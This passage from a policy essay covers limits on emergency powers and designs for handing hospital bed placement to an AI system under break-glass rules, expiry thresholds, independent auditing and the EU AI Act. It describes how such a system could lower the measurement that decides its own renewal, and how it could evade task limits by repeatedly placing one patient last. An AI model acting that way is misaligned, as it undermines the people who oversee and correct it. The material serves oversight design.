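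Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a law that has one operative sentence, which Counsel Stack reproduces. Of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that presidents declared between 1979 and July 2025, it is the only one Congress ended. President Biden signed the law, but he had already planned to let the emergency end in May. The case is therefore little evidence of whether Congress can end an emergency against a president's wishes.

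### Proposals for shorter clocks

Most American reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. They disagree about how long a president should be able to act alone. Three of the proposals below are bills from 2019. *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser 2026) contains the Brennan Center's proposal. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin 2026) presents the most recent one, by the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin.

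| Proposal | President acts alone for | After Congress approves |
|---|---|---|
| Reed bill (House, 2019) | 60 days | The emergency can continue |
| Lee bill (Senate, 2019) | 30 days | Congress votes again after a year |
| Paul–Wyden bill (Senate, 2019) | 72 hours | Congress votes again every 90 days |
| Brennan Center (2026) | 30 days | Congress votes again after a year |
| Braver and Somin (2026) | 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is sitting | The emergency continues under new legislation |

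The strictest of the 2019 bills, from Senators Paul and Wyden, also had the largest exception. It exempted emergencies based on IEEPA, then 30 of the 33 in force, because Congress would otherwise have had to vote every 90 days on sanctions against North Korea, Iran and many others. With 51 emergencies, that schedule would mean about 200 votes a year, and members would soon stop reading what they were renewing. The Cato commentary described a yearly vote on sanctions as better than a complete exemption. Braver and Somin would limit IEEPA measures to 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and would let courts examine whether the claimed threat was real.

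Support for reform crosses party lines. Somin (2026), in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*, places the Brennan Center well to his left but endorses most of its recommendations, especially those on emergencies. In 2024, House and Senate committees approved reform bills by large margins, but Congress did not enact them. A president can veto such a bill, just as he can veto a resolution ending an emergency. Diamond expects Trump to veto reform, which would leave the matter to the courts for the rest of his term.

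If Congress passed one of these proposals, presidents could no longer renew emergencies alone. The change would limit them less when their party controls Congress, because every proposal allows renewal by simple majority, as Israel's law does, and none adopts Ackerman's rising threshold.

### How an AI handoff could outlast its expiry date

Expiry rules have failed through routine renewal, the use of another statute, a captured majority and conversion into ordinary law. An emergency handoff to AI would be most exposed to conversion into ordinary law. France needed new legislation to keep its emergency police powers, but a health region may need no special power to buy software. When the emergency order for the bed-placement system lapsed, the region could try to keep the system under an ordinary supply contract, and if its existing powers allowed this, no legislature would have to vote. The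 region could also switch to a milder law, as South Africa did, by reclassifying the system as advisory while busy staff accepted everything it proposed. Routine renewal would be a danger for much the same reason as in Israel. Ambulance schedules and hospital staffing would soon depend on the system, so a vote against it would disrupt them too. A captured majority would matter less, since a popular system might win opposition votes anyway. Returning decisions to people would also be harder than returning Washington's police to local command, because most of the region's coordinators would be working in the vaccination centres.

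## Deciding when a crisis is over

Legislators who vote on renewing an emergency have to judge whether the crisis is over, but the law seldom specifies how. Johnson calls this the "exit problem". Drafters of constitutions carefully set out who may declare an emergency, then assume that normal government will return. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* finds that European constitutions limit the duration of emergencies through fixed periods, regular reviews and absolute maximums, all of which follow the calendar regardless of whether the danger has passed.

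An end condition is the stated fact, measurement, date or finding that ends an emergency grant. The order for the bed-placement system could use any of the five main kinds.

| End condition | Possible wording in the bed-placement order |
|---|---|
| A date | The grant ends on 30 June |
| An event | The grant ends when the temporary hospital at the fairground opens |
| A measured threshold | The grant ends when bed occupancy has stayed below 85 percent for 14 days |
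| An official's finding | The grant ends when the health minister finds that hospitals can cope without it |
| A cap on total use | The grant ends when the system has placed 39,000 patients |

### How each kind works and fails

A fixed expiry date is useful because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But whoever sets the date early in an epidemic has to guess how long the epidemic will last. If the guess is too short, the legislature has to extend the emergency powers, and extensions easily become routine.

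Ending an emergency when a specified event occurs suits damage that someone can repair, or a war that a treaty can end. The public can usually see that the event has happened. The typical failure is that the event never happens. Israel, for example, is still waiting for a peace that would end its emergency of 1948. People may also disagree about whether the event has occurred, as when engineers have repaired a hacked network but the intruder still has a working password.

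A measured threshold follows the danger more closely than a fixed date does, and it can end the grant early if conditions improve. But anyone who chooses the measure, collects the data or influences the result also influences when the grant ends.

An official can weigh facts that no formula anticipated. But the official who decides whether a crisis is over often also holds the emergency power, and will be blamed if the danger returns a week after that power ends. Declaring that the threat continues is much safer for the official. When President Trump renewed the September 11 emergency in 2025, the finding in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025) was that "the terrorist threat continues".

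A cap avoids the question of whether the crisis is over. A cap of 39,000 placements lasts 13 weeks at 3,000 placements a week. If the epidemic worsens and the system has to place 4,500 patients a week, the cap is reached in less than nine weeks, so the grant runs out fastest when the region needs it most. Officials can also use a capped grant for something other than its intended purpose. In 2008 Congress created a bank rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and President Bush used some of the money to rescue carmakers. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, point out that the fund was specifically for financial institutions and that the Senate had already voted down a rescue for the carmakers.

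It is usually better to combine a threshold with a date, and end the grant at whichever comes first. The threshold can then end the grant early, and the date forces a vote if the threshold is never met.

### Crises with no natural end

Some threats go on indefinitely, so waiting for them to disappear means keeping the emergency powers forever. The United States declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and the president extended it for another year in March 2026 (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, Federal Register, 2026). No single event could end such a threat. A threshold based on the number of intrusions would be unreliable, because defenders who search harder find more of them.

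The war on terror has the same difficulty, since no one can sign a treaty on behalf of future terrorists. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported the latest extension in September. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, Michael McConnell concludes that the extraordinary powers President Bush invoked in 2001 have become routine.

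The end of a technology race may be even harder to identify. In August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over rival countries' advances in sensitive military and surveillance technologies. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) extended it in August 2026, listing those countries' "comprehensive, long-term strategies" among its reasons. A race like this has no agreed end. A government will want to catch up if it is behind, and can always warn that its lead is shrinking if it is ahead.

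An endemic disease, meaning one that keeps circulating, is the easiest of the four. In January 2021, California lifted its regional stay-at-home order while warning that the pandemic was "far from over" (California Department of Public Health, *Public Health Officials Lift Regional Stay at Home Order for All Regions*, 2021). It could do this because its threshold was based on intensive care capacity, which can recover long before a virus disappears. The same approach could work for cyber intrusion. A grant could end once network operators have shown they can contain a typical attack with their own staff, even though attacks continue.

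The US national energy emergency is an example of a government declaring a lasting condition to be an emergency without setting a test for when it is over. President Trump declared it on 20 January 2025 and extended it a year later. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026) cites inadequate supply and infrastructure, high prices, an unreliable grid, and harmful policies of the previous administration and some states. These may be real problems, but the notice doesn't specify how much supply would be enough or what price would be low enough.

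Diamond argues that the administration has used this emergency to promote fossil fuels without going through Congress. Federal agencies have relied on it to keep coal plants from closing and to cut back environmental reviews. The president's opposition to wind power also contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new capacity, enough for almost 10 million homes. A government can prolong an emergency in this way, by helping to cause the shortage it cites.

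### Whether AI makes emergencies permanent

The law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, so emergency powers were limited mainly because emergencies were "rare and time limited". He thinks AI removes this limit by helping attackers more than defenders, which keeps the country under heightened threat all the time. Competition with China could have a similar effect, because officials can always argue that there is no time for Congress to deliberate.

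In his example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, banks or water treatment. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency powers, and AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis might pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring remains in place for the next emergency.

Declared emergencies have often been neither rare nor short, so his historical claim needs qualifying. It is more accurate about the crises behind them. The fighting or panic usually did stop, which made new measures harder to justify. His prediction about attackers is also uncertain, because defenders have AI too. He himself cites federal systems that block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year.

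A permanent threat from AI would not by itself justify permanent emergency powers. The usual reason for bypassing a legislature is that it can't act in time, but a legislature that has faced the same threat for three years has had time to pass a law. Rozenshtein's practical warning is still serious, because presidents may claim emergency powers anyway and courts may let them.

### Emergency measures that are meant to last

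Rozenshtein treats it as a failure when emergency measures outlive the crisis. So does the traditional theory, on which emergency powers exist to restore the situation before it. Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, had already argued for exceptions. They think a government may sometimes use an emergency to change society, provided that the measure meets four conditions:

- It follows a severe crisis.
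- It is transparent and has a time limit.
- It has broad political support, including from the opposition.
- It does not discriminate, even indirectly, against vulnerable groups.

The last two replace the usual test that a measure be necessary and proportionate. A measure designed to transform society would always fail that test, because it does more than is needed to restore the old situation.

On their analysis, Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt fail because neither had broad support. Bush's rescue of the carmakers passes because leaders of both parties backed it. So does Next Generation EU, a pandemic stimulus programme that almost doubled the European Union's budget and moved large sums from richer northern countries to poorer southern ones.

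Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work for the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation, object that a transformative measure is by definition not temporary. They also think agreement during a crisis is illusory, because frightened people rally behind the government and critics fear looking disloyal. And they think the test for consensus is too flexible, because Congress had refused money for both the carmakers and the wall, yet only the wall fails the test.

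Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that consensus is never enough without the stricter rule against discrimination, and that they keep the time limit so that support based on fear does not become entrenched. They intend the test for courts in stable democracies. Their reply answers the worry about frightened majorities better than the worry about permanence. A time limit can end the authority to spend money, but what the money built will remain. The EU would need a new decision to continue the spending, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, proposed in 2024 that it make key elements of the programme permanent.

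A region that came to think its bed-placement system was worth keeping could likewise put it to a separate vote after the epidemic, when opponents could speak without seeming to obstruct the emergency response. It would also have to examine whom the system had harmed. Chachko and Linos mention that ordinary discrimination law may not cover geographically isolated communities, and a system that fills beds efficiently might keep sending patients from remote villages far from home.

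### A worked example with two thresholds

Suppose the emergency order lets the AI system take over once occupancy has stayed above 95 percent for seven days, and ends the grant once occupancy has stayed below 85 percent for 14 days. Events could then unfold as follows.

| Days | Occupancy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 96% | The grant opens on day 8 |
| 8–40 | Between 88% and 97% | The grant stays open |
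| 41–50 | 84% | Ten days count towards closing it |
| 51 | 86% | The count goes back to zero |
| 52–65 | 83% | The grant closes on day 66 |

With a single threshold of 95 percent, the grant could have opened and closed repeatedly between days 8 and 40. Each time, the region would have had to recall coordinators from the vaccination centres and then send them away again. The longer wait before closing also reduces the risk of mistaking a quiet week for the end of the epidemic.

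The lower number also reflects what people can manage. If the region has 4,000 beds, 95 percent occupancy leaves 200 free. About 430 patients need a bed every day, so most of them have to wait for someone else to go home. At 85 percent, 600 beds are free, which is more than a day's patients need, so a coordinator with a telephone can usually find one.

Governments and researchers used similar rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany's "emergency brake" of April 2021 imposed restrictions on a district after three consecutive days above 100 new infections per 100,000 people in the past week. The restrictions ended after five consecutive working days below that number, according to a translation of the health ministry's website from DVIDS (2021), a US military news service. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* simulated lockdowns that began when England had more than 2,240 new cases a day and ended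 when the number fell to 896. In the simulation, two lockdowns totalling 19 days prevented a second national peak but not an outbreak in Leicester. A regional average could similarly fall below 85 percent while one town's hospital was still overflowing.

Some indicators change slowly enough that one threshold can work for both starting and ending controls. *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* simulated controls that began and ended at the same level of intensive care use, equivalent to 3,000 occupied beds nationwide. The model predicted that controls would rarely switch on or off, because they take a long time to affect intensive care use.

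A wide gap can keep a grant open too long. If the region's hospitals are 88 percent full in an ordinary winter, the grant won't close until spring at the earliest. The simulations in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* showed a related trade-off, in which cautious triggers made lockdowns much longer and loose ones let hospitals run out of space. Before choosing 85 percent, the drafters should check how often occupancy was that low before the epidemic.

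### When the AI system affects the measurement

The bed-placement system might lower occupancy without any change in the epidemic. The number of occupied beds is roughly the number of patients placed each day multiplied by their average stay in days. Suppose the epidemic has raised the average stay to 8.9 days. With 3,000 placements a week, patients occupy about 3,810 of the 4,000 beds, or just over 95 percent. If the system then sends more patients straight to the right ward and so shortens the average stay by a day, occupancy falls to about 3,390 beds, or just under 85 percent.

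Occupancy would fall by the same amount if the epidemic ended and patients recovered a day sooner, so a fall doesn't show whether the crisis is over or the system is holding it down. If the region ends the grant because occupancy has fallen, hospitals may fill up again within weeks. But if it credits the system for every low reading, it will never have a reason to end the grant. California faced the same ambiguity when it used the pressure on hospitals to decide whether to lift its stay-at-home order. Its public health department credited the order itself, along with easier transfers between hospitals, with relieving that pressure.

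The most direct way to find out is a trial in which the region switches the system off in one district that has its own hospitals and handles a fifth of the patients, or 600 a week. This would take 24 coordinators. Switching it off for randomly chosen patients would work less well, because the coordinators would benefit from beds that the system had freed elsewhere. The trial should last at least a month, since patients the system placed will still occupy many beds for the first week or two. It would also need a safety rule, such as restoring the system if occupancy in the district stays above 92 percent for three days.

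When a government withdraws an AI system as a trial, coordinators who are out of practice may do badly at first, which would make the system seem more necessary than it is. The trial is much riskier if the system blocks cyberattacks, because one successful intrusion could do lasting damage. The government might then have to run the trial on a copy of the network or on an unimportant part of it.

Another remedy is to add a measurement that the system can't influence. Placing patients in different beds doesn't change how many people catch the disease, so the order could require both low occupancy and a low infection rate before the grant closes. The infection rate wouldn't work for a lockdown, which is meant to reduce infections. For a cyber defence system, the government could count attacks on decoy computers that the system does not protect.

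### Who does the measuring

California's health officials imposed the stay-at-home order and also produced the figures used to decide when to end it. Under the state's rule, a region could leave the order when officials projected that more than 15 percent of its intensive care capacity would be free in four weeks. They released the Greater Sacramento region on 12 January 2021, when about 8 percent was free. Thompson reported in *California Withholds Data for Assessing Stay-at-Home Orders, Catching Local Officials Off Guard* that the state refused to publish its projections because they might cause confusion.

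After criticism, California released a chart, described in Fox LA's *California reveals data used to lift stay-at-home order*, projecting that Southern California's free intensive care capacity would rise from zero to 33.3 percent in four weeks. The projections may have been sound, and in this case officials used their discretion to end restrictions, but outsiders could not check the figures before the orders ended. Germany separated the two roles more clearly. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021) explains that the infection figures of the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, were decisive.

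Rozenshtein warns that a president's own AI systems may soon assess threats and decide what counts as an emergency. This could prolong a grant even if the AI has no desire for power. For example, if an update makes a cyber defence system classify more traffic as suspicious, the threat will appear to grow, and the case for keeping the system will appear stronger. Secrecy would make such an error hard to find. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI that is hard to understand and also classified for national security reasons.

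An independent measurer would need the original data, such as bed counts sent directly by hospitals, and staff who could analyse them without the AI system. It would also need the authority to order that the system be switched off for a trial period, because no one can tell from the data alone what would happen without it. In national security cases, its staff would need security clearance. Rozenshtein proposes an inspector general for AI with technical experts and access to classified systems, but he acknowledges that agencies can capture their inspectors and that a well-informed Congress may still defer to the president.

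The measurer's findings should therefore end the grant without a further decision by the minister. The order should also treat missing data as a reading below the closing threshold, so that an agency can't prolong its powers by withholding figures. A cyberattack could also interrupt the reporting, so the rule would need a few days' grace.

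## Powers approved in advance and opened only in a crisis

A region in the first week of an epidemic has very little time to write an order with two thresholds, an independent measurer and a rule for missing data, but it could write one before a crisis. A break-glass protocol is a power that a legislature or agency approves in advance for use only in a crisis, under fixed limits, with someone logging and checking every use.

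### How hospitals break the glass

The idea comes from hospital record systems. Hospitals restrict which staff can open which records, but an unconscious patient may arrive with an allergy noted in a file that the doctor on duty has no right to see. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis from Norway, explains that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy. Hospitals therefore let clinicians override the block. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes a version in which the user has to authenticate again and give a specific reason, and compliance staff monitor each access.

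A full protocol has seven parts, shown here for a hospital record:

- **Trigger:** the patient is in danger and the ordinary rules block the record.
- **Named holder:** a clinician whom the system can identify may open it.
- **Scope:** the override covers that patient's record and no other.
- **Time limit:** access lasts for one session.
- **Log:** the system records who opened the file, when and why.
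- **Automatic closing:** access ends without anyone having to remember to end it.
- **Later check:** someone else reads the log and asks questions.

*Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes a working example from the record service Patients Know Best. Emergency access ends when the clinician next logs out. Registered patients get an email about the access, and the organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every override.

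Unlike a power opened only in a crisis, a standing delegation also applies in ordinary times. A central bank, for example, can set interest rates without anyone activating its power first. A waiver excuses someone from a particular rule, as when a ministry lets the region buy software without a tender, but it need not come with a log or a closing date. Improvised action has no limits set beforehand. The head of the bed-placement desk might switch on an AI system on the worst night of the epidemic and seek permission afterwards.

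### Whether the exception became routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a record system at a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on overrides. It found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by override, and about 45 percent of the system's users had done so, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021).

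The later check had also stopped working, because the log was so big, and so many of the reasons in it were standard phrases, that nobody could feasibly search it for misuse. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* reports a similar result from a simulation of a large hospital, where checking even a few percent of the entries would take a great deal of work.

In May 2009, a hospital in Porto introduced an override for genetic reports. Portuguese law lets only a defined group of professionals see genetic information, but the hospital's system hadn't enforced this before. After the change, anyone outside the group who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 such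 attempts up to December 2012, and found that the user gave up at the warning in 45 percent of them.

The other 3,071 attempts went ahead, while the authorised group made 567 accesses. People outside the group made 84 percent of the successful accesses, the same share as before the warning existed. Many of them stopped at the warning, but they were also trying more often, about 127 times a month instead of 47. Part of that increase probably came from the rise in genetic reports on file, from 2,875 to 7,774.

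The reasons users gave suggest that many of the overrides were ordinary work. In 40 percent of the overrides the user ticked a box claiming urgency, and in 27 percent a box claiming that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. In the rest, users wrote their own reason, and about half of the time they wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. A doctor who orders a test expects to read the result, so the list of authorised people was probably too short. Giving a reason had also become a habit. One of the three heaviest users ticked the same box all 131 times, and another typed the same explanation 124 times.

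In Australia's national health record system, overrides stayed rare but were mostly unnecessary. Patients can restrict who sees their record, and a provider can override the restriction if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported in *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1 percent of all accesses. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2 percent of cases, so there was nothing to override in the rest.

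The agency running the system asked providers to explain each use in writing. Some never replied, and some replies indicated a possible breach of the law. The ANAO found that the agency had not reported any of these cases to the Information Commissioner.

Healthcare providers used the emergency override in Australia's My Health Record system 6,557 times in 2022. For *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024), the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies, deliberately including some with a high privacy risk. All 300 had used the override that year, yet 145 of the 222 that answered the question said they had not. Fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs. Almost half of the 89 that had a written policy of recording each override kept no such records.

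These figures are a poor guide to how often a region would open a protocol for bed placement, since a single opening would cover 3,000 decisions a week. They are more useful for designing the protocol. If any ward manager could open it for a busy weekend, its use would probably spread as it did in Norway. Frequent use can also mean that the ordinary arrangements are inadequate. A region that opens the protocol every January probably needs more coordinators. The Australian agency asked for explanations, but a provider that ignored the request faced no consequences.

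### The case for deciding in advance

Writing the rules early gives people who dislike them time to object. In a quiet year, the region can also test the AI system by running it on the records of a past epidemic, comparing its placements with the ones the coordinators made, and checking whether it sends patients from remote villages too far from home. The region also has time to negotiate with the supplier. A region that needs a system within days will accept the supplier's price, and probably its terms on who owns the logs.

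Chatham House, a policy institute in London, similarly argues that governments will have no time to negotiate an international response from scratch in a crisis caused by AI, so they should keep "off-the-shelf" agreements ready. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases called hydrofluorocarbons. A full draft led by the United States existed years before a deal was politically possible, which sped up the final agreement. But a draft treaty binds nobody until states adopt it, and Chatham House accepts that its use still depends on political will. A break-glass protocol goes further, because the approval has already happened. The institute also proposes national contingency powers, which are closer to such a protocol because they would start automatically under predefined conditions. They would remain subject to courts and strict transparency.

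*Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026) adds a legal argument, criticising American laws that give financial regulators vague emergency powers. The Federal Reserve, for example, may lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances", which the statute doesn't define. In 2008 it used this power to rescue the insurer AIG with $85 billion, and took a 79.9 percent stake without clear authority. Courts have since become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a vague law, and Menon fears that regulators will hesitate in the next panic because a judge might undo what they did. If Congress fixed the triggers, scope and duration of these powers beforehand, officials could act with confidence and courts could check their actions against definite limits.

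Menon's best model is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Before a president can use it to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. An order for an emergency handoff could likewise require specific findings, for example that hospitals are full and the coordinators can't keep up.

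### The case against

Drafters can't list every crisis. Menon also praises the Stafford Act, the main American disaster relief law, for naming the natural catastrophes it covers, but its list, which runs from hurricanes to drought, leaves out epidemics. When a text omits the crisis that happens, officials must either do without the power or stretch the words, as Hungary's government did in 2020 with a clause that didn't mention pandemics. Menon concedes that regulators would lose the freedom to act when no trigger is met, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile. Losing that freedom would do fairly little harm in bed placement, because the coordinators could still do the work on the first day of an unforeseen crisis. It would do much more harm in a cyberattack that people are too slow to stop.

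Plans also go out of date, and a plan built around AI software does so quickly. Two years after the tests, hospitals will have opened and closed wards, and the supplier may no longer support the version the region approved. Officials would have to choose between an old system that passed the tests and a newer one that nobody has tested on their hospitals. The approval should therefore expire too, perhaps after a year, unless the region repeats the tests.

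The most serious objection is Ackerman's worry that officials will use whatever emergency powers exist. Once the region has a signed order, tested software and a paid contract, a director who leaves the system locked while patients wait in corridors will have to explain why. The Porto hospital's experience doesn't answer this objection, because its warning added an obstacle where there had been none, whereas a protocol for AI removes obstacles, such as tenders and trials, that officials would otherwise face on the day of the crisis. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what officials would do without the protocol. It adds limits if they would improvise with AI anyway, but makes a handoff more likely if they would have kept to the telephone.

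Dividing emergencies into tiers, as China does, can keep the strongest powers harder to reach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the country has extended its emergency planning to AI. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September for generative AI services set four levels of severity and divide the response into four phases: prevention and preparedness, early warning, rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

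Both documents concern emergencies that AI causes, but the tiers would also suit handoffs to AI. In a bad influenza winter, the bed-placement system might be allowed only to propose placements, while in a full epidemic it would be allowed to act alone. Planning for recovery from the start also makes sense, since the order that sends coordinators away can set out how they will return.

Tiers don't help in a crisis that nobody foresaw. For such crises, Chatham House recommends fixing an arrangement's core in advance and making the rest modular, so that governments can fit it to events. In a handoff, the core would be the limits: how long any AI system may act alone, what it must log and who can stop it. The region can set these limits without knowing what the next crisis will be. It could then choose from a list of tasks that it has already tested.

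### A model protocol for bed placement

This invented protocol uses the thresholds and staffing figures from the earlier examples, with a milder tier added.

| Clause | Wording | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved system and version | Version 4.2, as tested in May. Approval lapses after 12 months without a new test | Software rejects other versions. People run the tests |
| Permitted tasks | Assigning patients to beds. The system may not discharge patients, change their treatment or refuse them a bed | Software blocks the forbidden commands. People look for indirect effects |
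| Highest level of delegation | After 7 days above 90 percent occupancy, it proposes a default. After 7 days above 95 percent, it may act alone | Software holds back unapproved placements. Only people can make the approval a real decision |
| Who opens it | The regional health director and one hospital's medical director together, or their named deputies, with a written reason | Software requires both keys. People judge the reason |
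| How long it stays open | 60 days at most. The regional council must vote to reopen it | Software runs the timer. People hold the vote |
| What it logs | Each placement, the other beds free at the time, the distance travelled and any change by a coordinator | Software copies each entry to an outside auditor at once |
| What closes it | 14 days below 85 percent occupancy, the end of the 60 days, or an order from either director or the auditor | Software applies the threshold and the date. People give the orders |
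| Return of the work | The system only proposes for the first 14 days after closing, while the coordinators come back | Software lowers the level. People release and recall staff |
| Later check | Coordinators review 150 random placements a week. If the region leaves a serious finding unanswered for 7 days, the system may only propose | Software draws the sample and lowers the level. People review the placements |

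Opening the protocol takes two people, but any one of three can close it. The seven-day rule in the last row is a response to the Australian experience, and it gives the region a reason not to stay silent.

### Where the software lock stops working

Software can check a program's version by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's files that changes if anyone alters them. This works if the region runs the program on its own computers, but if it runs on the supplier's servers, the region mostly has to trust the supplier.

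A timer is equally simple, but someone administers the computer it runs on. If that person works for the health director, the director can have them change the limit from 60 days to 90, so the auditor should hold the only key that changes the limits. The limits apply only to the approved system, so they can't stop a ward manager from asking an ordinary chatbot where to send a patient. The region would need a staff rule against that and someone willing to enforce it.

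The limits on tasks are harder to enforce than they look. Designers can easily remove a system's command to refuse a patient. But when there are more patients than beds, repeatedly placing the same person last has almost the same effect as refusing them, and the log contains no forbidden command.

Closing needs the most help from people. A hospital clinician who logs out of a record has usually finished with it, but patients still need beds the day after the bed-placement system stops. If the lock shut while the coordinators were still in the vaccination centres, officials would override it within hours, and they would be right to. The 14 days in which the system proposes placements for approval ease the change, because 40 coordinators can approve them all while the other 80 return. The software can lower the level on the right day, but the vaccination centres have to release the coordinators,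 who must still know the work, and that takes drills in the years between crises.

The later check needs only two coordinators, because they review a random sample of 150 placements a week. If 2 percent of placements were bad, harming 60 patients a week, the sample would miss all of them in only about one week in 20. But if the system mishandled just three patients a week, all from one village, the sample would miss all three in about six weeks out of seven. The coordinators should also read every placement that sends a patient unusually far from home.

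## Acting first and seeking approval afterwards under the EU AI Act

A region with no protocol ready may still want to switch on an AI system in a crisis. Article 46 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows approval after use, which means an authority can act at once and seek the required permission during or after the act. This rule comes closer to regulating an emergency handoff than any of the constitutional clauses and disaster laws described so far.

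Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it affects the safety of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or does sensitive work listed in the Act, such as controlling borders, assisting judges or triaging emergency patients. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that such a system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. It is normally completed before anyone uses the system.

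The bed-placement system would probably be high-risk, because choosing who gets a scarce bed is close to triage. The region might try to avoid that classification by describing the system as advisory. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes an exemption for systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and using patients' records to predict how ill they will become is probably profiling.

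### What Article 46 allows

Officials may need a new technology before its supplier has finished the assessment, because getting it quickly can be crucial for health, safety and the environment. *Recital 130*, on the European Commission's website, gives this as the reason for the exception.

Article 46(1) covers permission in advance. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, may respond to a justified request by authorising a specific high-risk system that has not completed its assessment. The reason must be exceptional and concern public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission covers only that country and lasts for "a limited period" while the assessment continues. The supplier must complete the assessment "without undue delay", but the Act sets no maximum number of days.

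Under the second paragraph, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission if there is an urgent and exceptional reason of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. Danger to a forest or a factory is not enough by itself. They must then request permission during or after the use, "without undue delay". If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard all its results and outputs. A regional health service is not a police force and may not be a civil protection authority, so it might have to ask first or persuade the civil protection agency to start the system.

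Article 46 waives the usual assessment procedure, but the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses on the Act's list, including triage, suppliers ordinarily assess their own systems, so no public authority normally has to examine the bed-placement system before the region starts using it. Oddly, in an emergency an authority does have to confirm that the system complies. An authority with two days to decide would probably rely on the supplier's own documents.

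The authority must then tell the European Commission and the other member states about the permission, although police may keep sensitive operational data secret. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the permission is deemed justified. If another country objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved, then decides whether the permission is justified. If it decides against the permission, the national authority must withdraw it. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, and the Act does not suspend the permission in the meantime. The Act requires outputs to be discarded after a refusal, but not after a withdrawal.

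Medical devices and most other regulated products follow the emergency exceptions in their own laws rather than those in Article 46. A public body that uses a system under an advance permission must still assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but it may be exempt from sending that assessment to the authority.

### Fixed deadlines for biometric identification

The Act has two other rules that let police act before they have permission. Both concern remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that real-time systems capture biometric data, compare it and identify people live, whereas later identification uses existing material, such as security camera recordings.

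Article 5 bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, except to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even for these purposes, police may use it only if their country has passed a law allowing it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes police biometric identification as banned in practice until a country passes such a law (*How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*).

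| Rule | Trigger for starting without permission | Deadline for asking | Approver | If the approver refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46: unassessed high-risk system | Urgent reason of public security, or imminent threat to life or safety | "Without undue delay" | Market surveillance authority | Use stops, and the user discards all results and outputs |
| Article 5: real-time identification | Urgency that makes it impossible to ask first | 24 hours | Judge or independent administrative authority | Use stops, and police delete all data, results and outputs |
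| Article 26: later identification | Targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, with no urgency required | 48 hours | Judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review | Use stops, and police delete the personal data linked to it |

An officer must submit the request within 24 or 48 hours, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for the judge's answer, so the system could keep running for days while the request is pending.

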